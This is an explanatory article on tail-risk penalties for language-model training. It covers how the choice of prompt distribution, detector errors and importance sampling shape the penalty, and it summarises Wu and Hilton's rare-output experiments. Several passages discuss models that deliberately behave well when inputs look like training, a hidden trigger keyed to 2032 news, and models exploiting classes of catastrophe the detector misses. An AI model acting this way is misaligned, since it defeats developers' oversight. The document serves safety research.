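# Choosing the prompt distribution for tail-risk penalties: token-level, deployment and model-generated prompts

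## What is a tail-risk penalty, and why does it need a distribution of prompts?

A tail-risk penalty is a term in a machine learning model's training objective that grows with the estimated probability of a rare, severe failure. Ordinary training improves a model's average performance, which hardly changes when one answer in a hundred million is disastrous. The penalty makes the objective depend directly on the estimated probability of such failures, so training can work to reduce it.

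A language model takes in one text (the prompt) and produces another, and whether it fails depends heavily on the prompt. To say how likely the model is to fail, we therefore have to specify a probability distribution over prompts. This is the input distribution, written D, and the penalty averages over it. The prompts in D could be random sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), a sample of what real users type, or the output of a second language model used to provoke failures. Each choice gives a different penalty, even for the same model and the same kind of failure.

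### The engineering assistant

The usual example comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 proposal by the Alignment Research Center. In it, a powerful AI system, M, helps with engineering projects. Given a project description x, it suggests an action, M(x). Its owners want it never to suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The Center uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though bad, does not.

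A failure detector, C, examines the suggested action and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. (The Center calls it a catastrophe detector.) The scenario assumes that C can help train M but takes too much compute to check everything M produces afterwards, so the owners can't run it on every suggestion and block the bad ones. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, suggests picturing C as a weaker, more trustworthy model with an extremely large amount of compute for thinking through the consequences of each action. Blocking can also be dangerous when a high-stakes situation has no safe fallback action.

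The failure probability of M under D is then

$$p_D(M) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

the chance that a prompt drawn from D leads M to an output that C marks as a failure. The notation treats M as deterministic. As Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, pointed out, a model that samples its answers at random makes little difference, since one can count the random bits as part of D. C may also need to read x along with M(x), because some actions are harmful only in context.

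### From a probability to a training term

Written as one objective, training with a tail-risk penalty looks for a model that minimizes

$$L(M) + \lambda\,\hat p_D(M).$$

L is the ordinary loss, which measures how badly M does its normal work. The coefficient λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for a lower risk, and the hat on p marks an estimate. When the true value is about 10⁻¹⁰, λ has to be enormous before the second term matters, so a developer might instead penalize the logarithm of the estimate, which responds to relative changes. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion post from October 2024, explains that gradient descent (the method of small corrections used to train neural networks) can reduce the estimate if it is a differentiable function of the model's parameters.

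Most of the difficulty is in estimating the probability of failure. The obvious method is to draw n prompts from D, run the model and count failures, but for probabilities well below 1/n the count is almost always zero, which provides no training signal. The problem was known before it was studied in language models. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) showed that plain random sampling can miss a trained agent's failures entirely, sometimes even when evaluation uses as much compute as training did. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formalized the problem for language models as estimating the probability that an output has a yes-or-no property, given a model and a formally specified D, when random sampling is too weak to do it.

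Estimating a failure probability below 1/n requires a method other than counting failures. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, C fires only when an action scores too high in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose an analyst finds a feature inside M responsible for each of the 20 high scores, and each feature is active on one prompt in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which the analyst can calculate without ever seeing a failing prompt. Real networks are harder to analyze, and the Center reported that its own methods of this kind had not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution richer in failures and then corrects for the difference. It also concedes that accurate estimation is computationally intractable in general (at least NP-hard). It hopes rough estimates will be enough, reasoning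 that catastrophic actions are so complex that a harmless model would practically never produce one by chance, so even a crude estimate could identify a model that sometimes produces them deliberately.

Training against a rough estimate is risky because gradient descent may find changes to M that lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, raises this worry in *Low Probability Estimation*, a post criticizing the program. The penalty is still a proposal. Wu and Hilton's experiments estimated probabilities on small models but did not train a model to lower them.

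### What adversarial training lacks

Adversarial training is a standard way for developers to reduce failures. A red team (people or programs that try to break the model) searches for prompts on which the model fails, the developer trains the model until it no longer fails on them, and the search starts again. The method needs a concrete failing prompt in every round. The Alignment Research Center gives three ways a model can complete this training and still fail later. Users may come across inputs that the red team never considered. Some users will search for failures with more resources than the red team had, and users often break the safeguards of AI systems shortly after release. Finally, an intelligent model may deliberately avoid catastrophic behavior whenever its input looks like training.

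The number of prompts is also a problem, because a model may run on far more of them in deployment than in training. Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ per prompt and, generously, that testing and deployment draw from the same D. A red team that tries a million prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing any failures, while a billion prompts in deployment would produce ten on average. These failures would occur without an attacker or any mistake by the red team.

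In principle the penalty avoids this, since it needs a probability rather than an example. In practice the advantage depends on the estimator. Importance sampling still has to find failing prompts before it can weight them, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that training on such an estimate is essentially adversarial training. Hilton still sees a difference in aim, because adversarial training may deal only with how one particular adversary finds failures, whereas a good estimate has to cover the whole range of failing prompts.

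Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. For example, suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit summary. Finding an input that gives one chosen output is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

### The red team as a distribution

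A red team that finds no failures can still provide a distribution for a penalty to use. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the team as a random process that produces prompts, with the topic, persona and wording varying by chance. This process defines a distribution D, which includes prompts the team could have written but didn't. The failure probability under D is the chance that the next prompt the process produces causes a failure.

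Suppose 100,000 prompts are tried and none produces a failure. The failure probability over that list is exactly zero, so a penalty that averages over the list has nothing to reduce. The process that generated the prompts may still have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, which a penalty could reduce. The same holds for any finite list because, as the Center notes, developers who cannot find a failing prompt cannot write a list that contains one. They need a distribution broad enough to give failing prompts some probability, however small, without anyone having to identify them.

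In a talk, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until the newspaper articles in its prompt indicate that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. To trigger this by hand, testers would have to forge a convincing 2032 newspaper without knowing who will be president. With a distribution, they can randomize the president's name and every other detail they cannot guess, and hope that some combination would be convincing. An estimator that works from the model's internals might then detect the risk even if no tester ever samples the right combination. An audience member asked why the failure probability on an ordinary distribution should be representative of a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training faces the same difficulty, since testers must think up plausible situations either way, but he was not sure that this was a good answer.

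Matolcsi is more doubtful. He argues that it is hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and harder still to predict that a model will misbehave somewhere in that distribution when one cannot point to a single case. But he separates two uses of the number. Estimating how often a model will fail in deployment requires a D that matches the prompts it will meet there, whereas if the number is only something to push down during training, D can be any distribution that makes the model better.

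The Center's later plan leans towards the second use. In *Competing with sampling*, a post about its work in 2025, one process adjusts D to raise the failure probability while another adjusts M to lower it. *Where did D go?*, a reader's reply, points out that the post's formal results instead fix the input distribution in advance, usually as a uniform or Gaussian one, so they don't cover the adversarially chosen D that motivated them.

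### One model, three failure probabilities

Wu and Hilton's formal problem allows any D that can be specified exactly, but they experimented only with token-level distributions, which draw each token of the prompt independently from a stated list of frequencies. One such distribution, over English words, produced a prompt that begins "ating. is invent School not found from cm an in one". Deployment traffic, the prompts and contexts that a model receives from real users and systems, looks nothing like this. For the engineering assistant, a typical item might be "Check whether a 12-metre timber footbridge can carry forty people at once." A red-teaming model is a language model prompted or trained to write prompts that make another model fail. It might produce "Nobody will ever visit this island again, so design the pest control without any containment step."

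Suppose an assistant fails on only one prompt, a ten-word request. A token-level distribution that draws ten words from a list of 5,000, all equally likely, produces that request with probability 5,000⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻³⁷. If one user prompt in fifty million is that request, the failure probability under deployment traffic is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the red-teaming model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The assistant's failure probability is defined only for a given D, and here it changes with D while the model and the detector stay the same. With the same λ, a penalty that is substantial under the red-teaming model is negligible under random tokens.

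Complete knowledge of M would not remove this dependence. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and a sample of 10,000 prompts in which each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, about 8 × 10⁻¹². But untrue prompts may well tend to be unkind too, in which case this estimate could be off by orders of magnitude. That correlation is a property of the prompts people write, so analysts could study the model's weights thoroughly without finding it.

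### What the detector has to get right

The penalty counts whatever C flags as a failure, so C's errors become errors in the penalty. The Alignment Research Center requires that C have a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe, and that a useful model exist that almost never triggers it.

Let r be the true probability of a catastrophe under D, h the share of catastrophes that C catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that C flags by mistake. Then the quantity that the penalty lowers is

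$$h\,r + f\,(1 - r).$$

A low h is tolerable if it is above zero. If C catches one catastrophe in a thousand, the first term shrinks by a factor of a thousand, but an estimator that can handle tiny probabilities may still distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. If C can never catch some class of catastrophes, h is zero for that class and the penalty does nothing to discourage it. A model that could identify the class could then act catastrophically and still look harmless.

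False alarms are especially damaging because real failures are so rare. If r is 10⁻¹⁰ and f is one in a million, mistaken flags outnumber real ones by at least ten thousand to one, and nearly all of the training pressure goes into removing harmless outputs. The Center compares the problem to image classifiers, which attackers can fool into giving almost any wrong answer by crafting the right picture. The choice of D also matters because odd prompts tend to produce odd outputs, and a detector that works well on engineering plans may be unreliable on replies to random words.

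Wu and Hilton avoided the issue by counting a "failure" whenever the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, which a program can check without error. The Alignment Research Center calls this unrealistic because a simple filter could block a single dangerous token. It suggests that more complex detectors can be just as formal. For example, one could define "writes buggy code" by giving the model's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and recording a failure if the answer ends in yes. This definition is exact, although GPT-4 may be wrong about the bugs.

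For real catastrophes, the Center says it does not know how to build a C with both properties, although it expects estimation to be the harder part of the program. By default, it pictures C as a weaker, trusted model with several advantages over M. This model could take more time, question M about each part of a proposed action, run its own experiments, and flag any part it does not understand. Flagging these parts raises the share of real catastrophes that C catches, but it also raises the rate of false alarms, most of all when D is made of random tokens, because M's output may then contain very little to understand.

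## How do support and weighting decide which failures are penalized?

Suppose the detector works perfectly, so we only have to choose the prompt distribution D. D affects the penalty through its support (the prompts it gives nonzero probability) and its weighting (how probable each of those prompts is). A short calculation shows how each affects the model during training.

Let f(x) be the elicitation probability of a prompt x: the chance that the model, sampling its output at random, fails on that one fixed prompt. For a deterministic model f(x) would be either 0 or 1, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with. When the model samples its outputs, f(x) changes smoothly with the parameters. The failure probability under D is then

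$$p_D = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x).$$

### One training step

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise it fastest. Training steps the opposite way. Since D does not depend on the parameters,

$$\nabla p_D = \sum_x D(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

Each prompt x contributes its own gradient multiplied by its probability D(x). Doubling that probability doubles the contribution, and a prompt outside the support contributes nothing.

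Such a prompt can still improve, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A small step of size η on the mean penalty changes the elicitation probability of some other prompt y by about

$$\Delta f(y) \approx -\eta \sum_x D(x)\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(y).$$

The dot product is positive when the same parameter changes would reduce both failures, and y then improves through generalization. If the products average zero, y doesn't change, and if their average is negative, repairing the prompts in the support makes y worse. We can't predict which will happen from D alone, because it depends on how the model computes its outputs.

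The same problem arises with a model's outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model happens to sample it. Otherwise the probability falls indirectly, either because training raises the probability of other outputs and the total must stay at one, or because training on similar outputs generalizes. For a prompt outside D, only generalization can lower the elicitation probability, because the elicitation probabilities of different prompts don't have to sum to one and lowering one doesn't force another to change.

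A very small D(x) often has the same effect as zero. If training draws a million prompts at each of a million steps, a prompt with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ has about one chance in 10²⁸ of ever appearing. A penalty that relies on sampled prompts will almost certainly never act on it, even though it is in the support. The difference between 10⁻⁴⁰ and zero matters only if the estimator can calculate the contribution of prompts that were not sampled.

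### Penalizing the logarithm

A developer who penalizes log p_D instead gets the gradient

$$\nabla \log p_D = \frac{\nabla p_D}{p_D} = \sum_x \frac{D(x)\,f(x)}{p_D}\,\nabla \log f(x).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the sum is the probability that the prompt was x, given that the model failed. The gradient of the log penalty is therefore an average over D conditioned on failure. Prompts on which the model never fails contribute nothing to this average, however common they are.

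Penalizing log p_D instead of the failure probability p_D multiplies the gradient by 1/p_D without changing its direction. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the gradient is a hundred million times larger, which keeps the penalty from fading as the model improves. But the log doesn't make rare failures count for more relative to common ones, so a failing prompt that is a thousand times as probable as another still gets a thousand times the weight.

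Moving the logarithm inside the average changes the objective and the relative weights of prompts, because the gradient of the mean of log f(x) multiplies each ∇f(x) by D(x)/f(x). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form for successes, for example on mathematical problems, where dividing by the success probability favors problems that the model rarely solves. It also proves that the gradient of the log success probability on one problem is an average over successful attempts only. The same proof works for failures, but dividing by the failure probability is unhelpful because it favors prompts on which failure is already rarest. Cutting f(x) from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³ would reduce the penalty as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, for prompts with equal D(x). A single prompt with f(x) = 0 would send the whole average to minus infinity, however the model behaved on other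 prompts. A log penalty on failures should therefore take the logarithm after averaging.

### Three failing regions

A hypothetical model has three separate flaws. It fails on certain nonsense strings, a few everyday requests, and a family of crafted attacks. Each is a failing region, a set of prompts on which the model fails for the same reason. The model always fails inside these regions and never fails outside them. The table gives each region's probability under three input distributions, with its share of the mean penalty in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

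| Failing region (invented numbers) | Token-level distribution | Deployment traffic | Red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | 10⁻⁶ (almost 100%) | 10⁻¹² (0.0001%) | 0 (0%) |
| Everyday requests | 10⁻³⁰ (10⁻²²%) | 10⁻⁶ (99.9%) | 10⁻⁴ (1%) |
| Crafted attacks | 10⁻⁴⁰ (10⁻³²%) | 10⁻⁹ (0.1%) | 10⁻² (99%) |
| Failure probability | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻² |

The first two distributions give almost the same failure probability, about one in a million, for different reasons. A developer who saw only these probabilities could not tell that one penalty would train the model on nonsense prompts and the other on everyday requests.

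Whether training removes a flaw also depends on how much the repair raises the ordinary loss. Suppose that repairing any one region raises it by 0.01, and that λ, the coefficient on the penalty, is one million. Under deployment traffic, repairing everyday requests lowers the penalty term by 1, but repairing crafted attacks lowers it by only 0.001, so minimizing the combined objective repairs only the everyday requests. With red-team prompts and the same λ, both repairs lower the combined objective, but the flaw on nonsense strings remains because repairing it doesn't lower the penalty. With the token-level distribution, only repairing the nonsense strings lowers the combined objective.

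The log penalty applies the same pressure as the total falls, so training could eventually reduce failures in the smaller regions too. How soon this happens depends on the ratios in the table. Under deployment traffic, crafted attacks make up half of the remaining total once training has cut the elicitation probability on everyday requests from 1 to about one in a thousand. Under the token-level distribution, everyday requests would count as much as nonsense strings only once the model failed on those strings just once in 10²⁴ attempts.

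These calculations treat the three flaws as independent. If the crafted attacks and the everyday requests trigger the same faulty computation, fixing one flaw may also fix the other, and the shares will understate what training achieves.

### From the average to the maximum

A developer who cares about crafted attacks but has only deployment traffic could keep D and change how the penalty combines the values of f(x). The simplest alternative to the mean is the power mean,

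$$\Big(\sum_x D(x)\,f(x)^s\Big)^{1/s},$$

which equals the mean at s = 1 and approaches the largest f(x) in the support as s grows. If only one region fails, and always does so, the power mean is that region's probability raised to the power 1/s. At s = 100 under the token-level distribution, this gives 0.87 for the nonsense strings, 0.50 for the everyday requests and 0.40 for the crafted attacks. At s = 1 these values differed by as much as 34 orders of magnitude. At the maximum all three are 1. Nonsense strings under the red-team prompts still give zero for every value of s, since no exponent can restore a prompt that D leaves out.

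A higher exponent has a smaller effect on training. In the gradient of the power mean, each ∇f(x) has a weight proportional to D(x) f(x)^(s−1). When the model always fails in two regions, f(x) is 1 in both, so the ratio of their weights is still the ratio of their probabilities. A higher exponent changes this ratio only once the elicitation probabilities differ. For instance, if training has halved f(x) in one region and left it at 1 in another that is a million times less probable, the two regions have equal weight at an exponent of about 21.

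In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) measured how slowly the power mean approaches the maximum in image classifiers. They took D to be uniform over small changes to an image's pixels and used the classifier's loss as f(x). For an ordinarily trained classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the power mean rose from 0.453 at s = 1 to 0.841 at 10, 2.718 at 100 and 4.991 at 1,000. An adversarial search found an average loss of 18.142. If these estimates are accurate, then for an image with exactly these values, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a random change being as bad as the adversarial one to no more than about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, a region so small that it can hardly affect the power mean even at s = 1,000.

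High exponents are also hard to estimate, because a few extreme prompts dominate the sum. At s = 1,000, plain sampling with 500 draws gave 1.216, well below the 4.991 from a sampler that moves gradually toward high-loss changes. Rice and colleagues also trained with this objective on handwritten digits. The adversarial loss after training was 7.363 with plain sampling at s = 1, 3.488 with plain sampling at s = 1,000, and 1.646 with the better sampler at s = 1,000. Training on CIFAR-10 was difficult because of the computation required.

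Another option, used in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), is to penalize a quantile, the smallest value that f(x) exceeds with probability at most a chosen tolerance ρ. This suits someone who can accept failure on a small fraction of inputs, but it is a poor choice for rare catastrophes. With a tolerance of 1%, the quantile under deployment traffic in the table is zero, although all three flaws are present. With red-team prompts it is 1, because the failing regions add up to 1.01%. Fixing the failures on everyday requests would reduce the total to 1% and the quantile to zero, even though every crafted attack would still work.

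In practice, Robey and colleagues trained on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages f(x) over the worst fraction ρ of D. CVaR is never lower than the quantile and is easier to optimize. For rare failures, however, it may have no advantage over the mean. If the failing prompts have a total probability below ρ and f(x) is zero elsewhere, the worst fraction contains every failure, so CVaR is exactly p_D/ρ and using it only multiplies λ by 1/ρ. To give the worst failures more weight than milder ones, the developer must set ρ below the total probability of the failing prompts, which may mean estimating an average over the worst millionth of D.

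Their experiments also measure how far protection against most random changes falls short of protection against an adversary. On CIFAR-10, their method classified 88.55% of images correctly under at least 99% of random pixel changes, while a classifier trained with a standard adversarial method did so for 82.32%. When an adversary chose the changes, the new method classified 0.71% correctly, compared with 47.07% for adversarial training and 1.25% for ordinary training, which includes no protection. These are image classifiers from 2022, and their random pixel changes differ greatly from a distribution over prompts, but the results are direct evidence that training can make failures rare under D while leaving almost every input open to attack.

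The maximum of f(x) over the support is the end of the scale. Weighting no longer matters there, so two distributions with the same support give the same penalty. Robey and colleagues note that the limit of these averages is strictly an essential supremum, a maximum that ignores sets of probability zero. If prompt length is limited, this equals the maximum over the support, because there are finitely many prompts and every prompt in the support has positive probability. Computing it would require finding the worst prompt, which is the search problem the penalty was supposed to avoid.

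Intermediate rules are also hard to tune, because an exponent such as s has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model, which leaves developers with little to guide their choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still listed this as a problem three years later.

### Sampling from one distribution, penalizing under another

The penalty does not have to average over the distribution that supplies its samples. Let q be a proposal distribution, one that a developer samples from because it produces more failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

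$$p_D = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right].$$

This is importance sampling. The ratio D(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, which makes a sample from q count as it would under D. The same weighting works for ∇f(x), so the weighted samples also estimate the gradient of the original penalty. *Advanced Simulation Methods* (2016), a set of Oxford lecture notes, states that q must be positive wherever D is. The penalty still depends on D's support and weighting, and q only affects how much work the estimate takes.

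With deployment traffic as D and the red-team prompts as q, the probabilities in the table lead us to expect about 1,000 crafted attacks and ten failing everyday requests among 100,000 red-team prompts. If all prompts in a region get the same weight, each crafted attack gets 10⁻⁹/10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ and each failing everyday request gets 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁴ = 10⁻². The thousand attacks then add 0.0001 to the weighted sum, and the ten everyday requests add 0.1. Dividing the sum by 100,000 gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost exactly the failure probability under traffic, but 99.9% of this estimate comes from ten samples. The estimate misses only the nonsense strings, which the red team never produces and which add very little to the failure probability under traffic.

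If the developer forgets the weights, the same samples give an estimate of 1.01 × 10⁻², about ten thousand times too high, and crafted attacks now account for 99% of it. This is the correct failure probability under q. Nothing would look wrong in training, since the penalty would fall and the model would improve, but the developer would be penalizing failures under q instead of D.

Adversarial training usually makes this replacement, because developers train on the red team's failing prompts without checking how probable each one is under any other distribution. Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler as long as the weights can be computed, which requires values for both q(x) and D(x). If q is a language model, q(x) is the product of its probabilities for successive tokens. A token-level D is just as easy to calculate, but a log of user prompts has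 no formula for the probability of a new prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as D, which would make that probability computable.

A badly chosen q can give misleading estimates even when it satisfies the support condition. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. With a finite set of prompts the variance is finite, but it can be enormous. Suppose a developer estimates the failure probability under traffic by sampling from the token-level distribution in the table. A billion samples would contain about a thousand failing nonsense strings, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶, and very probably nothing from the other two regions. The estimate would be 10⁻¹², which would look precise because it rests on a thousand failures but would be a million times too low. The method is still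 correct on average, because in extremely rare cases the sample would include an everyday request with a weight of 10²⁴.

If each prompt either always or never makes the model fail, the ideal proposal is D conditioned on failure, the same distribution that appeared in the gradient of the log penalty. Every sample would then be a failure with weight p_D, so a single draw would give p_D exactly. But calculating that weight requires already knowing p_D.

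### Tilting a distribution toward failure

A practical substitute is to start from D and make promising prompts more likely. Give each prompt a score, such as how close the model comes to failing on it, and look for the distribution q that has the highest average score without straying too far from D. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has strayed:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,D) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{D(x)}.$$

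It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if q gives any probability to a prompt outside D's support. The aim is to maximize

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,\mathrm{score}(x) - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,D),$$

where the temperature T sets the price of moving away from D. Wu and Hilton give the answer in a footnote without the proof, which takes only a few lines. Define the tilted distribution

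$$q^*(x) = \frac{D(x)\,e^{\mathrm{score}(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x D(x)\,e^{\mathrm{score}(x)/T}.$$

Rearranged, this definition says that for every prompt in the support, score(x) = T log Z + T log(q\*(x)/D(x)). Substituting this into J cancels the D(x) terms and leaves

$$J(q) = T\log Z - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q = q\* and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

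When the temperature T is high, q\* is almost the same as D. As T falls, q\* concentrates on the highest-scoring prompts in the support of D. A prompt with D(x) = 0 has zero probability under q\* at any temperature, whatever its score.

q\* also inherits D's weighting. The odds between two prompts x and y under q\* are their odds under D multiplied by e^((score(x) − score(y))/T). If the score only measures failure, two regions on which the model always fails have equal scores, so tilting leaves their odds unchanged. Under the token-level distribution, nonsense strings would stay 10³⁴ times as likely as crafted attacks at any temperature. To make the two equally likely, crafted attacks would have to score higher by about 78 times the temperature, based on something other than failure, such as sounding like a real request.

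The tilted distribution can serve as a proposal, with importance weights to correct back to D. Wu and Hilton used it this way. A developer could also penalize failures under q\* directly. If the score is f(x) itself and the tilt keeps up with the model during training, the average of ∇f(x) over q\* is the gradient of

$$T\log \sum_x D(x)\,e^{f(x)/T}.$$

This is another rule for aggregating f(x) under D, and it moves from the mean toward the maximum as T falls. Leaving out the weights here changes the objective in a known way. T still has to be high enough for training. Robey and colleagues report that the gradient of this kind of objective becomes unstable in deep networks at very low temperatures.

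Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of sampling bad outputs from a model. One tilts the model's own distribution toward low reward. The other keeps only outputs below a fixed reward threshold, which corresponds to conditioning on failure. The threshold did worse in limited tests. They suspect this is because it provides no signal when no sampled output falls below it, while a tilt always gives more weight to bad outputs than to slightly less bad ones. The same should hold for prompts, because a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing can guide a search before anyone has seen a failure.

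### When a low failure probability carries over

A developer who trains under D will usually want to know about some other distribution Q, such as next year's users. Suppose that for some constant K, Q(x) ≤ K·D(x) for every prompt x. Then

$$p_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; K\sum_x D(x)\,f(x) = K\,p_D.$$

If Q(x) ≤ K·D(x) for every prompt x, failure under Q is at most K times as likely as failure under D. This bound doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for any architecture and any kind of failure, including unanticipated ones. The smallest K that works is the largest value of Q(x)/D(x). No K works if Q includes a prompt outside D's support, but small gaps do little harm. If the inequality holds except on prompts with a total probability of ε under Q, the probability of failure under Q is at most K·p_D + ε, where p_D is the probability of failure under D.

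For a tilted distribution with scores from 0 to 1, the constant can be set to e^(1/T), because Z is at least 1 and so no prompt's probability rises by more than that factor. At T = 0.05 the factor is about 500 million, so a failure with probability 10⁻¹² under D has a probability below one in a thousand under the tilt.

K is much larger for the distributions in the table. Crafted attacks are ten million times as likely among red-team prompts as in deployment traffic, so K is at least 10⁷ when going from traffic to red-team prompts. A model that fails on one traffic prompt in a billion could still fail on one red-team prompt in a hundred, as it does in the table if training removes the other two flaws. K is at least 10³¹ when going from the token-level distribution to traffic. Guaranteeing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under traffic would therefore require reducing the token-level failure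 probability to 10⁻⁴⁰ or less and verifying that reduction.

The bound is weakest when Q puts all its probability on one prompt x. K is then 1/D(x), so the bound guarantees only that f(x) ≤ p_D/D(x). If D(x) is smaller than p_D, the model can fail on x every time without violating the bound.

Widening D to include every prompt the model might receive, as Wu and Hilton suggest, does not avoid the problem. The Alignment Research Center notes that adding noise to the training prompts widens D in this way, and that in the limit a uniform distribution must include every catastrophic input. But with the 48,262-token vocabulary of the small language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments, a uniform distribution over 20-token prompts gives each prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The bound could rule out certain failure on a given prompt only if the model's total failure probability were below that.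 The Center still thinks that making catastrophes rarer on random inputs might make them rarer in practice. If so, the improvement would come from generalization, because the bound guarantees nothing about any single prompt at failure probabilities that training could realistically reach.

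## What can be measured and penalized with simple token-level distributions?

Token-level distributions guarantee almost nothing about any single prompt, but they are the easiest setting in which to measure very small failure probabilities. Because such a distribution draws every token independently, the probability of a whole prompt is a product,

$$D(x) = D_1(x_1)\,D_2(x_2)\cdots D_k(x_k),$$

where k is the prompt's length and D_i lists the token frequencies for position i. A program can compute this exactly by looking up k numbers, and importance weights need that exact value. Sampling is cheap too, since no second model has to write the prompts. Replacing one token changes only one factor of the product. In text from a language model, the same replacement would also change the probability of every later token.

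Drawing each token independently makes coherent prompts rare. A position's list may contain only one token, so D can be a template with fixed wording and random blanks, much like the newspaper from 2032 whose details Hilton wanted to randomize. But the blanks can't depend on one another. If the president's name appears in five places and each blank draws from the same 1,000 equally likely names, the support includes newspapers that use one name throughout, but their total probability is only 10⁻¹².

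### Eight distributions and three small models

Wu and Hilton built eight token-level distributions, with prompts between 21 and 34 tokens long. The least structured, hex, produces strings of hexadecimal characters such as "aa5acbf6aad4". The camel distribution joins capitalized fragments of Python names, as in "LayoutCredServicesVirtual". Two others draw tokens at their frequency in Python code. One always starts with "if", and the other always ends with a colon. The caps distribution starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in random capitals and punctuation. The english and spanish distributions draw words and word fragments at their frequency in each language.

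The last distribution, icl, comes closest to a meaningful prompt. It is named for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Each prompt spells out ARCTHEORY using a random word that starts with each letter, so it might begin, for example, "A for American R for Return C for crack". It ends with a random letter and the word "for", and the model supplies the next word.

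They tested three transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's most probable next token was one particular target, such as "tree" in an example Hilton gave. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and counted how often every token came out on top. They then picked 256 targets at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (For hex, the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used them all.)

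Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Plain sampling is almost useless at that budget. A target with probability 10⁻⁵ appears 0.66 times on average, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear about once in 15,000 repetitions of the experiment. To avoid tailoring the methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on the first four distributions and tested them on caps, english, spanish and icl only after the methods were final. The results were similar on both sets of distributions.

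### Searching for failing prompts

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Both start from D and shift it toward prompts that give the target a high logit. A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token, and the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent and changes their frequencies. It repeats four steps:

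1. Draw 256 prompts from the current frequencies, which at first are those of D.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the input tokens. This estimates how much the logit would rise with any other token at a given position. Average these estimates over the batch and, with declining weight, over earlier batches.
3. Multiply each token's original frequency by exp(score/T), where the score is its average estimate and T is the temperature, then rescale so that the frequencies at each position add up to one.
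4. Give every prompt that produced the target its importance weight, count the others as zero, and average over the batch.

After 256 rounds, the final estimate is the average of the 256 batch averages.

ITGIS scores each token separately, so it can miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no token helps by itself, and changing the token frequencies at each position separately can't capture the condition that the two tokens match.

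Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles such combinations by taking a random walk over whole prompts. It starts from a random prompt. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token, and applies an acceptance rule to decide whether to keep the change. The rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each prompt in proportion to D(x)·exp(logit/T), a tilted distribution over complete prompts. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and used the 65,536 prompts from the next 2,048 steps. They adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for strings that break a chat model's safeguards.

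### Extrapolating from prompts that don't fail

The other two methods record what happens inside the model on ordinary samples from D and infer how often something more extreme would occur, so they don't need a prompt that causes a failure.

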